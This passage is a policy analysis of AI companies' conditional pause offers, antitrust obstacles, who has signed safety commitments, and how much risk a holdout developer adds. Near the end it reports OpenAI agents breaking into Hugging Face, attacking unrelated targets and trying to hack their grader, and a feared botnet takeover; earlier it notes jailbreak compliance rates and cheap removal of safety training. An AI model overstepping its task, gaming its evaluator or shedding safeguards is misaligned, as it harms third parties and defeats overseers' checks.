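It isn't obvious whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* notes that everyone may be safer slowing down together, while whoever slows alone risks defeat, but both points are also true of an assurance game. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would keep racing after all its rivals had stopped. Anthropic implies that it would not, but warns that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead.

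The answer may also depend on who is ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A pause worth 4 to the leader may be worth only 1 to the runner-up, and then more trust won't help. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who reasons that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies' models would advance anyway. That sounds like an assurance problem. But Liu is also especially opposed to Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI, and someone with that fear could reasonably reject a pause even if everyone kept it.

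### What AI companies have offered so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

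Anthropic made its own conditional offer in June 2026. It wrote that if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It added that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that somebody would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

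Anthropic's offer is weaker than the 1907 clause. Anthropic only "expects" to pause, so it would break no promise by continuing even if every condition were met. The offer is also harder to apply, because nobody has specified how close to the frontier a rival must be for its refusal to count. Anthropic would decide whether a refusal by a developer six months behind released it from the offer.

The following month, staff of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they do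 not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to don't want a pause, only the ability to have one. In terms of the game, the signatories are asking for better monitoring, so that each company would need less confidence in its rivals.

OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

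### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan a few days later. Its main advantage over the June offer is that it separates what a company can do alone from what needs other people's agreement:

1. **Unilateral:** each company gives independent evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Democratic:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
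3. **Global:** the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

The steps need not come in strict order, so a refusal at one level does not undo steps taken at the others. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match the evaluator commitment within a day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but the post does not commit xAI to anything.

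Amodei also divides the global step into measures of differing feasibility. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, but that tests before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He considers a limit on the speed at which AI improves itself just on the edge of possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argues for the speed limit because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, a government would lose less if a rival broke a speed limit than if it broke a pause, so governments could accept the limit with less trust. Good monitoring reduces that loss in much the same way.

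The early reactions show that the plan's weakest point is its need for every rival to agree. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" and Trump showed no interest, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks China may change its mind if its own companies' models start to look dangerous. Leicht argues that if even one major developer rejects the consensus, "we still face almost as much risk". On the earlier figures, that is true only if the developers' risks are fully correlated, the holdout is exceptionally dangerous, or the others give up their commitments in response.

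Later proposals have tried to define what the companies would agree to. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three ideas under discussion in the industry, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that developers agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

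Amodei has meanwhile become more firmly opposed to a complete stop. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that depends on Anthropic's own judgement and not on its rivals. The company has not withdrawn its June offer, but a rival deciding whether to trust that offer would have to consider the chief executive's scepticism.

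### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

Some companies' safety frameworks instead start with a promise to be careful and let the company relax it if a rival is careless.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

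Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in 2025. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the danger openly and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from the more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry.

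The argument that a second careless company adds little risk holds for only some dangers. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for making a weapon, another model with the same instructions makes less difference. But if each company might lose control of its own system, a second careless company adds a second chance of disaster. In the six-developer example with a holdout at 20%, the total yearly risk rises from 23.9% to 38.1% if all five members drop their precautions because of this argument. A framework could address this by letting members drop precautions only for dangers that a rival has already made widespread.

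### For and against the condition

The best reason for a conditional promise is that some companies would never make an unconditional one. A developer that would pause with the rest but is afraid to pause alone can make a conditional promise at little risk. The condition also gives a reluctant rival a reason to join, because if it refuses, it loses the benefits of a pause too. And it avoids the outcome Anthropic fears most, in which careful developers stop and the least careful one takes the lead. Anthropic says a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing.

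These advantages depend on the holdout wanting the agreement to succeed. A holdout that would rather race can end the pause by doing nothing, and an undecided one can demand major concessions before signing. India's reaction to the test ban suggests that some governments will also resist simply because they resent the pressure. In the six-developer example, a clause that cancels everything unless all six join is better than an unconditional promise by five only if it has more than about an 82% chance of bringing in the sixth, and few negotiators could be that sure of a rival.

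A condition also lets companies that never intended to pause hide their intentions, because each can truthfully say it is waiting for the others. The suspicion is strongest when the company making the offer is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and questions whether the industry should police itself. Being ahead does not make the offer dishonest, but it explains why competitors might want somebody else to write the terms.

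### Could an agreement to pause be illegal?

Even if every American developer were willing to pause and could check on the rest, their lawyers might still tell them not to sign an agreement to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead, a specialist in antitrust and AI, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

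Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and triple damages if it lost. A friendly federal government could not fully protect it, because state attorneys general can also sue.

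Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed scheme for such a pause. As Felstead summarises it:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once models meet agreed safety thresholds.

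This has an advantage over a general promise to pause if everyone else does. A test result triggers the pause, which covers only similar models, so the developers don't have to agree in advance that AI as a whole is too dangerous. A holdout can still undermine the third step by neither reporting its own failures nor stopping when others report theirs.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each one decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but the companies have little assurance that their rivals will pause too. A formal contract provides that assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that each developer could sign separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test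 would still hold back another company's products. Features that would make a pause reliable, such as notification, verification and consequences for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Even a public offer to pause if others do might carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive had used a call with investors to offer its only major rival a truce on prices, even though the rival had agreed to nothing. A safety pause is very different from a price rise, but in both cases a company publicly offers to do something if its rivals do the same.

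Amodei's answer is a narrow antitrust waiver. He says governments would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not take part in them. Constantin notes that the European Union could not easily do the same, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. That is right about testing and outside evaluators, which each company can arrange for itself, but it doesn't cover a joint decision to stop.

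Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because the industry is already concentrated enough to concern regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like them to explain when courts should weigh the merits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also remove the need for a conditional promise between American companies, though it would not bind developers abroad.

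### Promises that loosen by degrees

A promise can respond to a holdout without collapsing. In the six-developer example, suppose that the five members relax partway if the sixth stays out, so that each has a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster instead of 1%:

| What the five members do if the sixth stays out | Total yearly risk | Holdout's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay fully careful | 9.7% | 18% |
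| Relax partway | 14.1% | 40% |
| Drop the agreement | 26.5% | 100% |

The graded promise is worse than an unconditional one if all five would accept either. But if two of the five refused the unconditional promise, the total risk would be 16.8%, and the graded promise would be better.

The naval treaty and the later Geneva Conventions suggest how to write a conditional commitment. Some duties should hold whatever anyone else does, as the rules on prisoners now do between members. The rest should loosen only as far as the holdout's conduct requires, after notice and consultation. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival follows the same idea, though OpenAI alone decides when to loosen its safeguards and by how much.

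Whether a company would keep a promise alone also depends on the type of restraint. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety gates that a model must pass before development continues, and speed limits on progress itself. A safety gate delays a careful company only when its model fails, so the company might keep that promise alone. A speed limit delays it with every generation of models, so it is more likely to want the same from its rivals. Leicht thinks the American lead is now large enough for Congress and the president to consider restraining the country's developers without waiting for a deal with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. How much room depends on how quickly a Chinese developer could catch up.

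In November, Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals do, it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. The wait Anthropic has promised unconditionally is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

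Critics think the unconditional part is much too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI is improving itself, the most dangerous capabilities will still be six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

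## Who stays outside AI safety commitments, and how much of frontier AI do they control?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only large developers to have joined all four of the main safety commitments that AI companies have been able to sign since 2024. Google is missing from one, Microsoft from another and Meta from two, so whether a company counts as a holdout can depend on the commitment.

The table shows where twelve companies stood in early December 2026. Its last column records who took part in talks, because the Dumfries House Principles have no list of signatories.

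| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 | Dumfries talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Took part |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Took part |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Took part |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
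| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Took part |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Not named |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | – | No | Not named |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – | No | Not named |
| Alibaba | No | No | – | No | Not named |

A dash means the company is based outside the United States, whose government arranged the Accord. The formal signatory to the Accord for xAI is SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

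### The Seoul list has aged

The Seoul commitments came closest to being universal. Companies that signed them agreed to publish safety frameworks and promised not to release a model whose risks they can't contain. Eleven of the twenty signatories are American, including every large American developer of the time. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, two companies from the United Arab Emirates, two from South Korea, and three from China: Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax.

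DeepSeek was little known outside China in May 2024. It is now one of the country's best-known developers, but it is not on the list of signatories. Neither are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI, or American start-ups that appeared later, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. None of these companies seems to have publicly refused to sign, and it isn't clear how many were asked, so they are holdouts only in a loose sense. But a commitment that nobody updates will lose coverage as new developers emerge, even if every original signatory stays.

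### A code Meta refused and a law it can't refuse

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

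Before a major decision such as a release, a developer that accepts the safety chapter must identify the severe risks its model might pose, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards before going ahead. Four kinds of risk get special attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer may have to bring in outside evaluators if its model looks riskier than those already on the European market. It must also send a first report within days of a serious incident.

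About 25 organisations had signed the whole Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was among them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

Meta refused all three chapters. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first objection is odd, because the main attraction of signing is legal certainty, since regulators assume that a company following the Code is also complying with the law. The second is stronger, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without saying how, so almost any detailed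 method will go beyond the text of the law.

The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code, because it covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Meta has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Kroet reports that companies outside the Code should also expect more inspections.

Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the company to fix it, impose a fine, or have the model taken off the market, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion. Models already on the market before August 2025 have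 until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives a slightly later date and reports that more than 30 companies received letters about safety, security and copyright. Draft rules from October would give officials five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The same time limits would apply to Google, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not.

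It is unclear whether the AI Office can use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI is a full signatory of the Code, but that did not give officials earlier warning.

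A developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of the EU, but it then loses a large and rich market. Keeping an open-weight model out protects Europeans less, because they can download a copy elsewhere.

California's 2025 law similarly binds large developers regardless of which commitments they have signed. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI rules well beyond California.

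### An accord Meta drafted

Fourteen months after Meta refused to sign the EU Code, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the accord to a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support, and six companies signed at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026.

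The Accord calls for monitoring, outside audits, board committees and an internal team that checks whether a company's controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems they reveal, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had done this during tests. Companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

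Meta evidently doesn't object to safety commitments as such. The EU Code gives officials detailed grounds for judging a company's decisions, while the Accord lets each company pick its own auditor and write its own internal standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that wants to keep such judgements in-house could consistently refuse the Code and propose the Accord.

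Microsoft's and Amazon's absence is harder to explain. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both had accepted the EU Code, which is much more demanding. They may have thought that an agreement for companies that train frontier models was mainly for others, since each has a large business renting out computing power and selling access to other developers' models. But Nvidia signed, even though it earns most of its money from chips. When the companies agreed to deadlines in December, Stan still counted only the original six.

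### Paris and Dumfries House

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down a model, including during training and internal use. This goes further than most earlier commitments, and it matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

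Other parts of the declaration are weaker. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but promise no specific response. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks force. The governments that signed it promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise the need for clearer laws on who is liable for large-scale damage.

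Published versions of the Paris call differ on who has signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, and notes that others can still sign. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The wording also differs. Canada's version calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Neither wording creates a body to carry out verification.

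The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from both lists. None of them appears to have given a public reason. Google's absence is the most surprising because it had already accepted stricter terms in the EU Code, so it is unlikely to have found the declaration too burdensome. It may have had political reasons for not signing something its own government had not signed, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are also American, did sign.

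The idea of a holdout is harder to apply to the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at a Scottish estate in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, developed the ten principles with them in confidential talks. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists what they contain. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, be safe, honest and transparent by design, and remain under human control. Developers should be cautious at the frontier, and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly.

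Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles include no list of signatories, as Faisal (2026) observes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, although LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling several of these companies signatories. Without a list, nobody can say who has refused. Meta and xAI lose nothing by not being named, and the named companies have taken on no duty that anyone could accuse them of breaking.

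### Chinese developers have their own commitments

Only three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, and none of the country's largest technology groups did. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, and more companies have signed since.

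Like the Seoul text, the Chinese one commits companies to set up risk management teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and can't do, and study the dangers of frontier systems. But companies don't have to name a level of risk at which they would stop, which is the hardest part of the Seoul promise. Outsiders also have less to check, because companies don't have to publish a framework. Even so, DeepSeek and Alibaba have made some safety promises.

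Chinese law also already requires a lot of AI companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

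China's government can keep a chatbot off the market before it launches, which in that respect is stricter than anything in the United States. But its tests focus on politically forbidden speech, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, and were not designed to check whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. The 2023 rules also don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so the most dangerous stage of a frontier project could fall outside them. The government's AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance, not law.

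A Chinese developer that has joined no international commitment can still face more compulsory supervision than an American developer that has joined all of them. That supervision may do little to reduce the risk to other countries, because China designed it mainly to protect the Chinese state and Chinese users.

### Governments that declined

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

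The United States and Britain both rejoined at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where more than 80 countries, including China, endorsed the declaration. The text was voluntary, focused on economic growth and wider access, and left safety largely to technical cooperation. As with the UN's framework treaty on climate change, the terms were weak enough for almost everyone to join. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies at the summit separately promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages, which is useful but wouldn't restrain a dangerous model.

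Britain has since joined the Paris Call, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The United States still prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies, though some members of Congress want more. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have introduced a bill for a permanent AI safety board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Such a law would apply to Microsoft and Amazon whether or not they signed any commitment.

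China had signed the declarations at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and at the later summits in Paris and New Delhi. In July 2025 it also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Its absence from the Paris Call therefore looks more like a preference for other forums than a rejection of the subject, though the practical effect is the same.

### Weighing the holdouts

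For commitments about training, computing power is a better measure of a developer's importance than a count of signatures, which gives Google the same weight as a start-up. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI computing clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

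On those figures, the two most important governments missing from the Paris Call host about nine-tenths of the capacity, so the nine that joined have at most about a tenth between them. But companies are also members, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do most of their work on machines in the United States, so their signatures cover computing power that no signatory government controls.

The ranking changes again when we compare companies instead of countries. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together owned over half. By this measure, Google is the largest corporate holdout from the Paris Call, and the White House Accord misses a large share of computing power because Microsoft and Amazon are outside it.

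Microsoft's and Amazon's absence leaves a smaller gap in the Accord than it seems to, because much of the capacity in their data centres serves OpenAI and Anthropic, which did sign. A signatory's commitment still covers its training runs when it rents computing capacity from a company that didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon should therefore count as holdouts mainly for the models they build themselves, which have trailed the best.

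The picture is different when measured by users. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, and Google reported about 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant in May 2025. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since weekly users are more active than monthly ones and many people come across Meta's assistant while using WhatsApp or Instagram. But Meta clearly reaches a vast number of people, so its refusal to sign the EU Code matters more for harms such as manipulation. Audience size hardly matters for the risk of losing control of a model during training.

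A holdout's lag is the number of months its best models trail the members' best models. Researchers estimate it by taking a model's score on a set of tests and finding when a leading model first reached that score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

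Both estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Developers often use stronger models internally before releasing them, so the gap between the best American and Chinese systems could be larger or smaller than these estimates. The lag also varies by skill, and an average can hide an area where a Chinese model has caught up.

Among the American companies that develop the very strongest public models, only Google has not joined all four commitments, and the only one it is missing from is the Paris Call. Models from Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have been less capable.

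Downloads are a more relevant measure than computing power for models that nobody can recall once they are released. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. By this measure, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the most important holdouts, though they seem minor by computing power, and Amazon has almost no share. Downloads are an imperfect guide to use, since one person may download a model many times or share a single copy with thousands of others.

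For the Paris Call, which any company may still join, the heaviest holdouts are therefore:

- **By computing power owned:** Google, followed by Meta and Amazon.
- **By number of users:** Google and Meta, whose figures are too different to rank.
- **By the strength of public models:** Google, with the best Chinese developers seven or eight months behind the American frontier.
- **By downloads of open-weight models:** Alibaba and DeepSeek.

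Google's signature would therefore add the most on the first and third measures, but it would not affect the models that people have already downloaded from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The order is almost reversed for Seoul, because Google, Meta and Amazon are already members, and the main companies outside it are Chinese, with a modest share of the world's computing power and a large share of its open models.

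## How much danger does an AI holdout add?

A single AI holdout can undo most of the benefit of the members' precautions against some dangers and none of it against others. Much depends on how soon the holdout could cause the harm and how quickly everyone else could build a defence. The best Chinese developers trail the American frontier by seven or eight months, so in most of the examples below the holdout is eight months behind.

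### Misuse of a released model

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and ban the people who make them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids both measures and faces only the refusals trained into it. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The testers work for a rival government, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But stronger refusals would provide only limited protection, because people can retrain a model they have downloaded. In 2023 researchers undid most of the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

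Other safeguards are harder to remove. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered material on biological threats out of a model's training data. The model resisted a good deal of later training on that material, though it could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model that August, it trained a copy for misuse and found that even this copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. A holdout could filter its training data or run a similar test without signing a safety commitment.

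If it does neither, it can't recall the model, and copies can spread fast. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, though automated systems probably account for many of them.

The members' safeguards still delay the harm until the holdout catches up, and the delay is worth more if a defence is on its way. Suppose the members' care would prevent a steady amount of harm each month until a defence is ready. A holdout that then releases an equally dangerous model cancels this share of the benefit:

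share cancelled = 1 − (lag ÷ time until the defence is ready)

If the defence takes three years to build, a holdout with an eight-month lag cancels 28 of the 36 months of protection, or 78%. If the defence takes one year, the holdout cancels a third of the protection, and if it takes less than eight months, the holdout cancels none. Biological misuse probably belongs near the top of that range, because defences against a new disease, such as vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, are slow to build.

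### Cyberattacks

Defenders can repair software faster than they can prepare for an epidemic. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview, which the Council on Foreign Relations says could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Anthropic gave access only to about 40 organisations at first, and to about 150 by June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If the owners of important systems need ten months to fix what such a model finds, a holdout eight months behind cancels only a fifth of the benefit of withholding it, although a hospital whose old equipment never gets updates gains nothing from the delay.

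Open release also helps defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect them, modify them and use them for defence. A holdout that publishes a strong model therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and attackers gain more where security fixes are slow.

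AI systems may also launch attacks that nobody asked for. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right about the timing, a holdout eight months behind would reach that point 14 to 20 months after his September 2026 essay. The members would reach it first, and OpenAI, whose agents were behind the breach, has signed every major commitment.

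### Loss of control

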